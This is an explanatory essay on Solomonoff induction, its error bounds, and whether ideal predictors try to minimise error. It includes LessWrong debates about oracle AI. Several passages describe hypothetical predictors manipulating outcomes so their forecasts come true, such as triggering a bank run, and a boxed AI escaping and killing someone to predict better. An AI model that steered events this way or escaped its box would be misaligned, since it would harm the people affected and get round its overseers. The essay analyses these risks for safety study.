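# Solomonoff induction and whether ideal predictors minimise error or only assign probabilities

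## Whether a predictor tries to be right, and three tests that can tell

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Given the symbols so far in a sequence, usually of 0s and 1s, it assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the method as weighting hypotheses by their simplicity and updating the weights by Bayesian reasoning as data arrive. The hypotheses are all the processes that a computer program could describe, which makes the ideal extremely general but also means that no program can compute its forecasts exactly. The ideal is called the Solomonoff predictor, or M, and a program that stands in for it is called a computable approximation.

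M is very accurate, in a mathematically precise sense. Whether it *aims* to be accurate is a separate question, and for most purposes the answer doesn't matter. A forecast of rain has no effect on the rain, so a predictor that computes the correct probability and one that searches for the forecast with the lowest expected error will give the same number. The two can give different numbers when people hear the forecast and act on it.

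### The exchange of 2011

In April 2011, a user called Karl posted a proposal titled *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An oracle here is a machine that only answers questions. Karl wanted a fast and accurate approximation of Solomonoff induction that someone could give a research institute's past papers and ask for its future ones. Karl would start with a rough "program predictor", which guesses the outputs of other programs within a reasonable time. The next steps would be to use it to find a better program predictor, run that one, check its accuracy and repeat. Karl considered the finished sequence predictor "not dangerous in itself".

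Much of the discussion underneath was about that last claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the forum, had argued in an earlier essay that a machine able to answer hard questions needs goals, if only to decide how to think. One commenter thought this plainly wrong, since a box could just predict the next bit. A real, uncomputable box that printed the probabilities in Solomonoff's definition would have no tendency to manipulate its operator.

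A user called roystgnr replied that the trouble starts when the operators give the box data about what happened after its earlier forecasts. The first version of this argument relied on computational limits. Approximations tend to be more accurate when the thing they approximate varies less, and the future would vary less without unpredictable humans. The commenter objected that the box applies a formula to its input and prints the result, without trying to reduce variance, and asked roystgnr to explain the manipulation a little more technically.

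The technical version goes like this. A predictor has seen y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄, and announces x₅ as its forecast of y₅. As long as nobody acts on forecasts, a good rule has the form xₙ = f(y₁, …, yₙ₋₁), with past data going in and a forecast coming out. But people do act on x₅, so y₅ now depends on x₅ as well as on the past, and the old rule begins to give wrong answers however good it used to be. The predictor now needs an xₙ that satisfies

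xₙ = f(y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, xₙ),

where the forecast stands on both sides. A value that a function sends back to itself is a *fixed point* of the function, and roystgnr's translation of "fixed point" for this setting was "self-fulfilling prophecy". Some of the examples were grim. Ask who is likely to kill someone tomorrow, and the list will probably be much longer if the police are going to read it and break down doors than it would be in a world with no oracles, presumably because some of the people behind those doors would fight back. Ask for the chance of a world war within ten years, and the answer may be worse if governments that hear a high number respond by arming.

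The commenter who had defended the box conceded, adding that Solomonoff induction had at first seemed exempt because it is uncomputable. All its hypotheses are computable, so none of them can contain a copy of it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a computable approximation, which is a program like any other and may well appear in its own model of the world.

Another commenter agreed that the ideal predictor escapes the problem, but said this was because Solomonoff induction is "not attempting to minimise its error rate", not because it is uncomputable. Someone replied that if reality is computable, minimising error and matching reality are much the same, then retracted the reply as a misreading.

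A predictor's errors can be small without the predictor minimising them in the sense at stake in 2011, which concerns how it arrives at its forecasts. To minimise its errors in that sense, it would have to take several possible forecasts, work out what error each would lead to, including through its effects on the world, and announce the one with the least error. Long division gives correct answers without making any such comparison. A predictor that does make it is an *error-minimising predictor*, and the disputed remark amounts to saying that M is not one.

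### What happens between the data and the forecast

Whether the remark is right depends on what a predictor of Solomonoff's type does with its data. It outputs a probability, which can be any number from 0 to 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) mentions more restricted set-ups in which a predictor must output either 0 or 1.

A toy version with two hypotheses shows the procedure. Under one hypothesis, each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.9; under the other, the probability is 0.5. Both start with a weight of 0.5, so the forecast for the first symbol is their weighted average, 0.7. If a 1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to a 1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The products are 0.45 and 0.25, which rescale to about 0.64 and 0.36, and the next forecast is the new average, about 0.76. If a 0 had arrived instead, the weights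 would have become about 0.17 and 0.83, and the next forecast about 0.57. Revising the weights this way is called *conditioning* on the data, and a predictor that forecasts with such an average is a *mixture predictor*. M is a mixture predictor with infinitely many hypotheses.

The predictor multiplies, rescales and averages. No step in this arithmetic tests what would happen if it output 0.6 instead of 0.76. So far the 2011 remark looks correct.

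Error does matter in another way, though, and explaining how requires a measure of error. Two measures are standard. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Squared error* is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits if the event happens and 2.32 bits if it does not. Its squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

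At every step, Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual symbol. After any stretch of data, the weight is therefore proportional to the starting weight times 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the hypothesis's total log loss so far. A hypothesis that has been wrong a lot has almost no influence left on the forecast. The procedure is thus very sensitive to error, but only to errors that the hypotheses have already made. The predictor's own next forecast isn't scored until it has been issued and the event has happened.

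Log loss and squared error have something else in common that makes them suitable for judging forecasters. Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecaster announces p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right vanishes when p equals q, and the other does not contain p, so the forecaster does best by announcing q. With q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9. Log loss behaves the same way, averaging 0.88 bits for the honest forecast and 1.10 for the exaggerated one. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Many natural-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the size of the gap between forecast and outcome, an honest 0.7 would average 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

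The derivation treats q as a constant that the forecaster's announcement cannot change. This assumption is harmless when forecasting rain but bad when forecasting bank failures, because a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and make the failure more likely.

### The argument of 2012

Muehlhauser (2012) developed the worry about predictors further in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, drawing on a draft by Daniel Dewey. The post distinguishes oracles that have goals from systems that are more like very clever calculators. It counts the Predictor among the calculators, and defines it as a system that takes in data and produces a probability distribution over future data.

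Given a very large amount of data about the real world, such a predictor, P, will come to put high weight on some accurate model of the world, W. Because people consult P, W contains a model of P answering questions. When P is asked for the probability of some future data, its answer will be close to what W implies. But people in W react to the answer P gives there, so what happens in W depends partly on that answer. P's forecast therefore depends on its own effects. Muehlhauser concludes that P "selects" predictions that make themselves accurate, and hence has an implicit goal that the world should match its predictions, which need not agree with anything humans want.

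Muehlhauser admits that this is surprising, because a predictor is in theory just an enormous application of Bayes' rule and does not even search over its possible outputs. This admission weakens the argument more than it seems to. Even if the forecast does depend on its own effects, this only gives an equation that a correct forecast has to satisfy. (Whether W can contain P at all is a real question for M, and a different one for a program.) The equation can have several solutions, or none, and Bayes' rule provides no procedure for either case. To get from "depends on" to "selects", the argument needs a mechanism that picks among the solutions, or at least finds one, and it does not supply one.

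Several readers of the post responded to this gap. One thought the loop shows only that a simple predictor is incomplete and needs a further criterion, such as choosing forecasts by accuracy or printing "LOOPY" whenever the answer varies too much with the forecast. Another doubted that the loop would ever start, arguing that if P answers A, it predicts B, so it answers B and predicts C, and so on, until some inner model of P is too crude to model its own forecasts or the machine runs out of room. A third wanted a theorem showing that certain predictors become expected-utility maximisers, but noted that nobody could state one without first formalising uncertainty about the results of computations.

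In the bluntest reply, a commenter asked why Levin search would "want" its predictions to be right any more than wrong. Levin search runs all candidate programs side by side, giving more time to shorter ones, and is a natural starting point for approximating Solomonoff induction. On the face of it, such a system treats correct and incorrect predictions symmetrically.

This reply is too strong as it stands. A Bayesian mixture favours hypotheses that were right about the past, since the factor 2⁻ᴸ heavily penalises every wrong one, and a search that keeps only the programs that fit the data has the same preference. The reply does hold for the next forecast, because nothing in the search, as the commenter describes it, compares the forecasts it might announce by how they would turn out. It remains open whether preferring hypotheses that fitted past data could have an effect resembling a preference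 among forecasts when past forecasts helped to produce those data.

The same disagreement runs through *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape*, another discussion thread. One side imagined a machine that predicts a person's behaviour with 90% reliability while it stays in its box, and could raise that to 100% by getting out and killing the person. The other side answered that some AI systems only draw inferences from what they know, while planning agents also vary certain quantities to satisfy a criterion. A system built without a planning module does not spontaneously develop one. Somebody in the 2011 thread had made the same point about a chess program, saying that if its code only navigates trees of positions, it will not hit its opponent in the face with a rook, however much optimising power it has.

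This answer works well for systems whose code somebody has written out in full, but less well for systems shaped by training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle has an incentive to steer events and make the world more predictable if people evaluate it on its predictive accuracy. Its example is a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. The argument doesn't apply to M, because conditioning by Bayes' rule involves no such evaluation, but a training process may well include one. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* lists goal-seeking behaviour among the "proposed dangers" of predictors in general, without distinguishing between these cases.

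### Reaction functions and the three tests

Describing predictors with words like "want" and "select" has not settled whether they try to be right. It is easier to give each predictor a specific case and see what probability it forecasts. Each case needs only a *reaction function*, r(p), which is the probability that an event happens once the forecast p has been announced. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after the announcement, which means that r(p) = p and p is a fixed point of r.

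Putting r(p) in place of q in the formula for expected squared error gives

(p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

The first term is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and a self-consistent forecast brings it to zero. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is large when the event is a toss-up and zero when it is certain either way. The forecast could not change this variance in the rain example, but here it does. A forecaster who picks p to keep the total low therefore has a reason, separate from any concern with telling the truth, to prefer announcements that make the event nearly certain. This is a precise version of roystgnr's first, rather loose remark about variance.

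A commenter on the 2012 post proposed a way to remove the dependence: a random number generator occasionally makes the machine output no forecast, and the machine always predicts what will happen *given* that it outputs none. What happens in that case cannot depend on the number in a forecast. roystgnr saw a limit to this. Once governments and businesses rely on predictors to make decisions, the true forecast for a world without them may be that the economy crashes. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, took up a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about a related design, and found that a plain sequence predictor can keep the counterfactual feature without having a utility function. The tests below leave the dependence in place, because without it an error-minimising predictor and an honest calculator give the same answers.

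| Test | r(p), the probability of the event after forecast p | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| RUN | 0.3 if p is below 0.5, and 0.99 otherwise | 0.3 and 0.99 |
| DRIFT | 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 |
| CONTRARY | 1 if p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise | none |

In RUN, a bank run, a predictor publishes the probability that a shaky bank will fail this week. If the published probability is below one half, depositors leave their money in, and the bank fails from its existing troubles with probability 0.3. If it is one half or above, they queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 are therefore both correct, since each matches the probability of failure that results from announcing it. Their expected errors differ greatly, with a squared error of 0.21 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, and a log loss of 0.88 bits and 0.08 bits. A predictor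 that minimises expected error would choose 0.99, the forecast that ruins the bank. Aiming only to be correct gives no reason to prefer either forecast, so something else in the predictor's workings must determine which one it announces.

In DRIFT, the event is that a public appeal for money reaches its target. Donors prefer to back an appeal that looks likely to succeed, so the chance of success, r(p), rises with the announced forecast p. It rises in a straight line from 0.2 when the forecast is 0 to 0.8 when the forecast is 1, which gives r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecaster who announces 0.2 is therefore wrong, because the announcement raises the chance to 0.32. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is 0.5. At least one solution exists whenever r is continuous, because r(p) − p is zero or above at p = 0 and zero or below at p = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere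 in that range. Since DRIFT has only one self-consistent forecast, a predictor that announces anything other than 0.5 can't be explained as having chosen a different fixed point.

CONTRARY needs an outcome that changes abruptly as the forecast changes, such as a traffic jam on a mountain road when drivers respond to the radio forecast. If the radio puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, everybody takes the valley route and the mountain road stays clear. If it gives a lower chance, everybody takes the mountain road and gets stuck. No forecast is correct, and whatever the radio predicts, the squared error is at least 0.25 and the log loss at least one bit. *Introspective Forecasting*, a 2015 conference paper on forecasters that must allow for the effect of their own predictions, defines a quantity for the best correctness that any such forecaster can achieve and proves that there are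 limits to what they can forecast.

A commenter on the 2012 post had described this same reaction function, with a threshold of one half, and asked what a predictor would do with it. The comment also gave an example of the opposite problem, r(p) = p, where every forecast from 0 to 1 is correct once it is announced.

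## Solomonoff induction: how it assigns probabilities and what its error bounds guarantee

Testing M on RUN, DRIFT and CONTRARY requires an exact definition of M. Two nearly equivalent definitions are in use, one based on a computer with random input and the other on an average over hypotheses.

### A machine that reads coin flips

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, define M(x) as the probability that a universal monotone Turing machine's output begins with the string x when its input is a series of fair coin flips. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. A monotone one reads its input bits in order and cannot erase what it has printed, and a universal one can simulate any other monotone machine if the input specifies which. Any series of flips counts as a program.

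A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and a particular 11-bit program half as often. Adding these chances gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where p runs over the programs that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more. To avoid counting a program again with every string of irrelevant bits that could follow it, the sum includes p only if the machine needs all of its bits to print x.

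Short programs contribute most to the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns, even though no preference for them is built in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains this by starting from indifference, with equal weight on all programs of some large length ℓ. A 10-bit program that ignores the rest of its input is the beginning of 2^(ℓ−10) of them, and an 11-bit one is the beginning of half as many.

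M assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to a 1 following x. This is the fraction of M(x) that comes from programs whose output continues x with a 1. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with four is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Code | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONES | 0 | 1/2 | 1111… for ever |
| ALTERNATE | 10 | 1/4 | 1010… for ever |
| STOP | 110 | 1/8 | 11, then nothing |
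| COPY | 111 | 1/8 | the coin flips that follow its code |

The chance that the output begins with a 1 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16. COPY contributes 1/16, half of its 1/8, because its first flip could be a 0. The chance that the output begins with 11 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 21/32. So after a first 1, the predicted probability of another 1 is 21/32 divided by 15/16, or 0.7.

If the second 1 arrives, ALTERNATE drops out, and the remaining weights, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.76 for ONES, 0.19 for STOP and 0.05 for COPY. The forecast for a third 1 is then 0.76 plus half of 0.05, about 0.79. The forecast for a 0 is the other half of COPY's weight, about 0.02. If a 0 arrives anyway, only COPY remains. COPY lets a deterministic machine represent a random process, so the forecast stays at 0.5 from then on.

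The two forecasts, 0.79 and 0.02, add up to 0.81. The missing 0.19 is the weight of STOP, which never prints a third symbol. On a real universal machine, some programs always print nothing more after x, so M(x0) + M(x1) is always less than M(x). A function f is a *semimeasure* if f(x0) + f(x1) ≤ f(x) for every x, and an ordinary probability measure if the two sides are always equal. Solomonoff made the forecasts add up to 1 by dividing each by their sum, which in the toy case gives 0.97 and 0.03.

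### A mixture that nobody can compute

The other definition makes M a mixture predictor like the two-hypothesis example, with a far longer list of hypotheses:

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

Each hypothesis ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and its weight w(ν) is about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. *Lower semicomputable* means that some program can produce estimates of ν(x) that never decrease and that approach the true value, though there need not be a way to compute how far below it each estimate is.

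M(x) is also lower semicomputable. We can approximate it by running all programs in parallel for more and more steps and adding a program's share to the total whenever it prints x. The total approaches M(x) from below. But there is no general method for determining whether a program that has printed nothing for a million steps will ever print a symbol. No other algorithm can compute M(x) exactly either, by a diagonal argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

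The forecasts are harder to approximate than M(x) itself. A forecast is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates rise over time, so the estimated ratio can go down as well as up. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the forecasts are not even lower semicomputable. A program can still produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

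The hypotheses include machines that can stop printing because a program can list all monotone machines but cannot list exactly those that will keep printing. This larger class also includes M(x) itself, whereas participants in the 2011 discussion had assumed that none of M's hypotheses could contain M.

Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg cites a more exact theorem, that all the universal machines together yield the same set of functions as all the computable ways of choosing the weights. The underlying idea is that a mixture of deterministic worlds can represent any random process. For example, someone who is 60% sure that the cat is behind the first door and the dog behind the second is weighing two deterministic worlds, and forecasts a cat behind the first door with probability 0.6.

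### Dominance and the regret bound

For every string x and every hypothesis ν,

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

The inequality holds because M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms and the right-hand side is one of them. It is called *dominance*, and nearly every guarantee about M depends on it.

A predictor's probability for a whole string is the product of its forecasts for the symbols that occurred. Logarithms turn products into sums, so its total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality therefore gives

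M's total log loss ≤ ν's total log loss + log₂(1/w(ν)).

The last term is an upper bound on M's *regret*, its total loss minus that of the rival hypothesis ν on the same symbols. If a hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, M's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from. It also holds when M is normalised, because dividing by a sum below one only raises the probabilities M forecasts.

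In the toy example, ONES has weight 1/2, so the mixture can lose at most one bit more than ONES. On the sequence 1111…, ONES loses nothing, while the mixture loses 0.09 bits on the first symbol, 0.51 on the second and 0.35 on the third, a total of about 0.96 bits. It loses less than 0.05 bits on all later symbols combined.

### Solomonoff's theorem of 1978

The regret bound compares losses. Solomonoff's theorem is about the probabilities themselves, and it needs an assumption: some computable measure μ generates the data. Write K for the complexity of μ, and at each step take the gap between M's probability of a 1 and μ's. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the theorem as

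expected sum of (gap)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K,

up to a constant that depends on the machine. For a process with K = 100 bits, the squared gaps add up to about 35 on average, over the whole infinite future.

The derivation starts from the regret of M against μ and averages it over the sequences that μ generates. Dominance keeps this average, the *relative entropy* between μ and M, below K bits, which is K ln 2 in natural logarithms. It splits into one contribution per symbol. If μ's probability of a 1 is y and M's is z, the contribution is

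y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)),

and a standard inequality says that this is at least 2(y − z)². With y = 0.7 and z = 0.5, for instance, the contribution is 0.082 and twice the squared gap is 0.080. Summing over all steps, twice the total of the squared gaps cannot exceed K ln 2.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* also states the bound with the factor of one half. Rathmanner and Hutter omit the factor because they add up the gaps for both symbols, which are equal in size on a binary sequence.

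An infinite sum of squared gaps can stay finite only if the gaps shrink towards zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If the process is deterministic, the probability M assigns to the correct next symbol converges to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence made of every 74th digit of π, which a person would find very hard to recognise.

M's losses can stay large under Solomonoff's theorem even when its forecasts are nearly right. When a fair coin generates the data, M's forecasts settle near the true probability of 0.5, but M keeps losing about one bit per toss indefinitely. In the toy mixture, once a sequence has ruled out the other three programs, the total loss after n tosses is exactly n + 3 bits, where the 3 comes from COPY's weight of 1/8. Squared error also keeps accumulating, because the coin's variance adds 0.25 per toss however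 good the forecast is. The theorem limits only the part of the error that comes from getting the probability wrong.

The theorem also doesn't show when the mistakes will stop. With K = 100, the expected number of steps on which the gap exceeds 0.1 is at most about 3,500, but those steps could come at any time. After a long run of 1s, M even gives a slightly higher probability to a 0 when the length of the run is a simple number. For example, M gives a 0 a tiny probability after either 1,000,000 or 982,093 ones, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the probability is higher after 1,000,000, since a short program can print a million 1s and then a 0.

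The theorem also bounds an average over sequences. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) explains that some versions of M fail to converge on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness for μ. The chance of meeting a sequence where M fails in this way is zero, so this matters little for forecasting. The paper proposes a different predictor, which uses the computable measure that best explains the data so far. This predictor keeps Solomonoff's bound on the average and also has a finite total error on every sequence that passes those tests.

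### Doubts about universality and the choice of machine

M looks universal because it learns every computable process and its regret against every hypothesis in its class is bounded. Sterkenburg doubts that these two features make it a universally optimal method.

A method can only be called optimal relative to the methods it competes with. M does about as well as every computable predictor, but it is not computable itself. The move to semimeasures was meant to include M among its competitors, and this works for the function M(x) but not for the forecasts, which are what a predictor is supposed to deliver. M is therefore optimal only among predictors derived from lower semicomputable semimeasures, which Sterkenburg finds an unnatural description of the methods available to anyone. Being able to approximate M's forecasts does not solve the problem, because people have to stop approximating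 at some point and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which is not universal, and if no program could make that decision, the method was not available in the first place.

One could give up optimality and keep only the convergence theorem. Sterkenburg asks why anyone would then want semimeasures, since a plain mixture over all computable measures also converges and its forecasts always add up to one. That mixture must also be uncomputable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites a 2003 proof by Solomonoff that no computable predictor can satisfy his bound for every computable μ.

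The other reservation is that "M" names a family of functions, one for each universal machine. Changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem. But the constant has no upper limit, because the choice of machine is unrestricted. On any given sequence, two versions of M can assign probabilities that differ by any factor, and on some sequences their forecasts never converge.

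Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of universal machine can affect early forecasts. They describe a machine that gives probability 1/2 to a world containing only non-black things that aren't ravens, 1/4 to a world of only black ravens, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by endless ravens of other colours. A small remainder goes to everything else. At the start, the probability that all ravens are black is at least 75%. Seeing one black raven rules out the first world, leaves the other two almost equally probable, and lowers the figure to 53% or less if the remainder is 1%. Leike and Hutter prove that drops of this general kind occur on every universal machine. They don't see this as a fault, and they reject the principle that a black raven must always support the hypothesis that all ravens are black.

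These differences stop mattering in the long run whenever a computable process generates the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that Solomonoff induction succeeds asymptotically "even for terrible choices of the UTM" (universal Turing machine). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because real forecasts are made from finite data.

The same reservation applies to Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that M's success vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg answers that the proof of convergence uses only dominance, which any positive weights would supply. He seems right about convergence itself. The weights do affect how fast M converges, since K is small for processes with short programs, but which processes have short programs again depends on the machine.

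### Whether M minimises error

A reader of the theorems might object to the 2011 remark that Solomonoff induction does not try to minimise its errors, and could fairly ask what else an error minimiser would have to do. By M's own probabilities, no forecast has a lower expected log loss than M's. M's total loss also stays within a constant of every rival's in its class.

Once normalised, M does have the lowest possible expected log loss when the expectation is calculated from M's own probabilities, but this proves very little. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the same holds for any source of probabilities. A device that prints 0.9 for every event also has the lowest possible expected log loss if one uses 0.9 to calculate the expectation.

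Bounded regret is a substantial guarantee, which the device that prints 0.9 lacks because it loses 3.3 bits per symbol for ever on a run of 0s. But the proof needed only the fact that a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as each of them. As in the two-hypothesis example, the definition doesn't compare one candidate forecast with another. Theorists apply the measure of error separately from the definition. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), for example, uses the cumulative squared gap as its main criterion for evaluating predictors, and bounds it by relative entropy much as in the derivation above.

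A defender of the objection can still reply that the method of calculation is irrelevant. The average of a list of numbers minimises the total squared distance to them, even if the person calculating it only adds and divides. By this standard, M's forecast is a minimiser of expected log loss, and inspecting its outputs under log loss would not show otherwise.

The two descriptions imply different forecasts when the measure of error changes. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a system that minimises its expected penalty will forecast 1 when the probability is 0.7. M's formula contains no penalty, so its forecast remains 0.7.

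"M minimises error" is a correct theorem about certain scores, but it is wrong as a description of how M produces its forecast. The 2011 remark was about how M produces its forecast, and it is still correct. The theorem also holds the event's probability fixed while the forecast varies, so it gives no reason to expect M to favour a forecast because of the effects of announcing it.

### Adding a choice of action

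M can be part of a system that minimises expected loss, but the minimising step has to be added. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* distinguishes stating a probability as a goal in itself, as when a weather forecaster announces the chance of rain, from using the probability to choose the decision with the least expected loss.

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter adds an explicit decision rule, which uses the mixture's probabilities to calculate the expected loss of each available action and picks the action with the lowest. In his example, taking an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while taking sunglasses has a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. If the probability of rain is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.14 for the umbrella and 0.20 for the sunglasses, so the rule picks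 the umbrella even though rain is unlikely. Different losses could change the choice without changing the probability of rain.

Solomonoff's theorem bounds the sum of the squared gaps, which does not by itself limit the losses of such a system. For example, gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have squares that add up to about 1.64, but the gaps themselves add up to infinity. If the loss from each decision depends on the size of the gap rather than its square, the total loss could therefore grow without limit. Hutter proved separate bounds on the loss. According to the acknowledgements in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, Solomonoff encouraged the work.

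Let L be the total expected loss of an ideal decision-maker who knows μ, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The decision-maker who uses M instead has an expected extra loss of at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D is the relative entropy, at most K ln 2 up to a constant. For K = 100, D is at most about 69. If the ideal decision-maker loses 10,000, the user of M loses at most about 1,800 more. If the ideal loss is a million, the extra is at most about 16,800, or less than 2%. The extra loss may grow for ever, but it shrinks as a share of the total.

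Some kinds of loss allow stronger results. For log loss and squared error, the total extra loss stays finite. The number of wrong guesses is also finite when the sequence is deterministic and the rule always guesses the more probable symbol. Each wrong guess means that the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The total log loss is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis, so there can be at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses.

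Hutter also applies the general bound to a gambling game. A dealer throws one of two dice each round, choosing between them by a hidden computable rule. One die has four white faces and two black ones, and the other has two white and four black. The gambler stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. A gambler who knew the rule would make an average profit of 33 cents a round. One who bets on whichever colour M makes more probable can expect to be in profit after at most about 229 rounds for each bit of the process's complexity.

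These bounds leave little room for improvement. For any deterministic predictor that guesses symbols, Hutter constructs a class of processes containing one on which the predictor's expected number of extra errors is at least half his sharpest bound. He also proves that the mixture is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well under every hypothesis in the class and better under at least one. This is weaker support for the mixture, because the proof works for any positive weights and so gives no reason to prefer one mixture over another.

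All of the loss bounds require, as Hutter states, that the action not influence the environment. For example, carrying an umbrella does not cause rain (he sets the butterfly effect aside). RUN violates this condition because the action there is publishing the probability that a bank will fail, which determines whether the depositors queue.

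## The ideal predictor when its own forecasts affect the data

In RUN, M's forecast can influence a bank only if depositors see it, and M can account for that influence only if its data include the forecast. This leaves three arrangements. The forecasts may be *hidden*, so that nobody sees them. They may be *published* while M's data contain only the outcomes, say 1 if that week's shaky bank failed and 0 if it survived. Or they may be both published and *recorded*, so that each week's data consist of the announced number followed by the outcome. No program can compute M's forecasts, so all three arrangements assume that some device supplies them.

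Forecasts that nobody sees raise no new problem. Suppose banks fail with probability 0.3 when depositors hear no forecast. This process is computable, so Solomonoff's theorem applies and M's forecasts converge to 0.3. The claim that a box printing Solomonoff's probabilities would not manipulate its operator is trivially true if nobody reads its output.

### Recorded forecasts

When each announcement enters the data before its outcome, M can forecast the outcome given the announcement. Suppose the operator picks each week's announcement at random from 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99. The operator's random choice and the depositors' response together form a computable process, so M's forecast after an announcement of p converges to r(p). In RUN, M's forecast would approach 0.3 after any announcement below 0.5 and 0.99 after any other.

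The operator ends up with a table that has one probability for each possible announcement. Someone who wants to announce a correct number can look for announcements that match their own entries, which are 0.3 and 0.99. Someone who wants a low squared error would announce 0.99, and someone who wants the bank to survive would announce anything below 0.5. Nothing in M favours one of these uses over another. Because announcements are symbols in its data, M also gives each one a probability, which forecasts what the operator will announce based on past announcements. Here that probability would be about 1/99 for every number.

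One of the table's two weaknesses is that it is reliable only for announcements that keep occurring. If the operator never announces 0.5 or more, the hypothesis that depositors panic at high forecasts and the hypothesis that they ignore forecasts assign the same probability to every outcome in the data. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the ratio of their weights, and M's prediction after an announcement of 0.99 still depends on the prior.

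The table can also mislead when announcements carry information about the banks. Suppose that depositors ignore the announcements, but the operator is good at judging banks and announces 0.9 when a bank's accounts look bad and 0.1 when they look good. Failures will follow high announcements, and M will correctly forecast a failure after a 0.9. Announcing 0.1 would still not save a bad bank, so these forecasts should not be read as a reaction function. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same problem in an agent that applies M to a joint record of its own actions and its observations. A hypothesis gains weight if it made the agent's past actions likely, even if it predicts their results poorly.

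A harder problem arises if M's own output determines the announcements. No program can compute that output, so the process that produces the record may lie outside M's hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this by treating the agent's actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) partly answered a question that had been open for six years, about how much M can learn in the worst case. They consider sequences in which every second symbol copies the one before it and the remaining symbols are arbitrary. Although this pattern is easy to spot, for some choices of the arbitrary symbols M's probability for the copied symbol never converges to 1. This happens because M leaves some probability unassigned to any next symbol. The proof picks the arbitrary symbols so that M repeatedly gives almost all its weight to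 programs that print nothing more.

Normalising M removes this failure. Lattimore and colleagues prove that normalised M eventually predicts any part of a sequence that follows a deterministic, computable rule, however disorderly the rest is. They give no bound on how long this takes. CONTRARY is such a rule, so if the forecasts are recorded, normalised M eventually predicts that the road jams after a low announcement and stays clear after a high one, even if the announcements are its own. The result does not cover RUN and DRIFT, where the reactions are random. Lattimore and colleagues left random rules as an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter still describe it as open fourteen years later.

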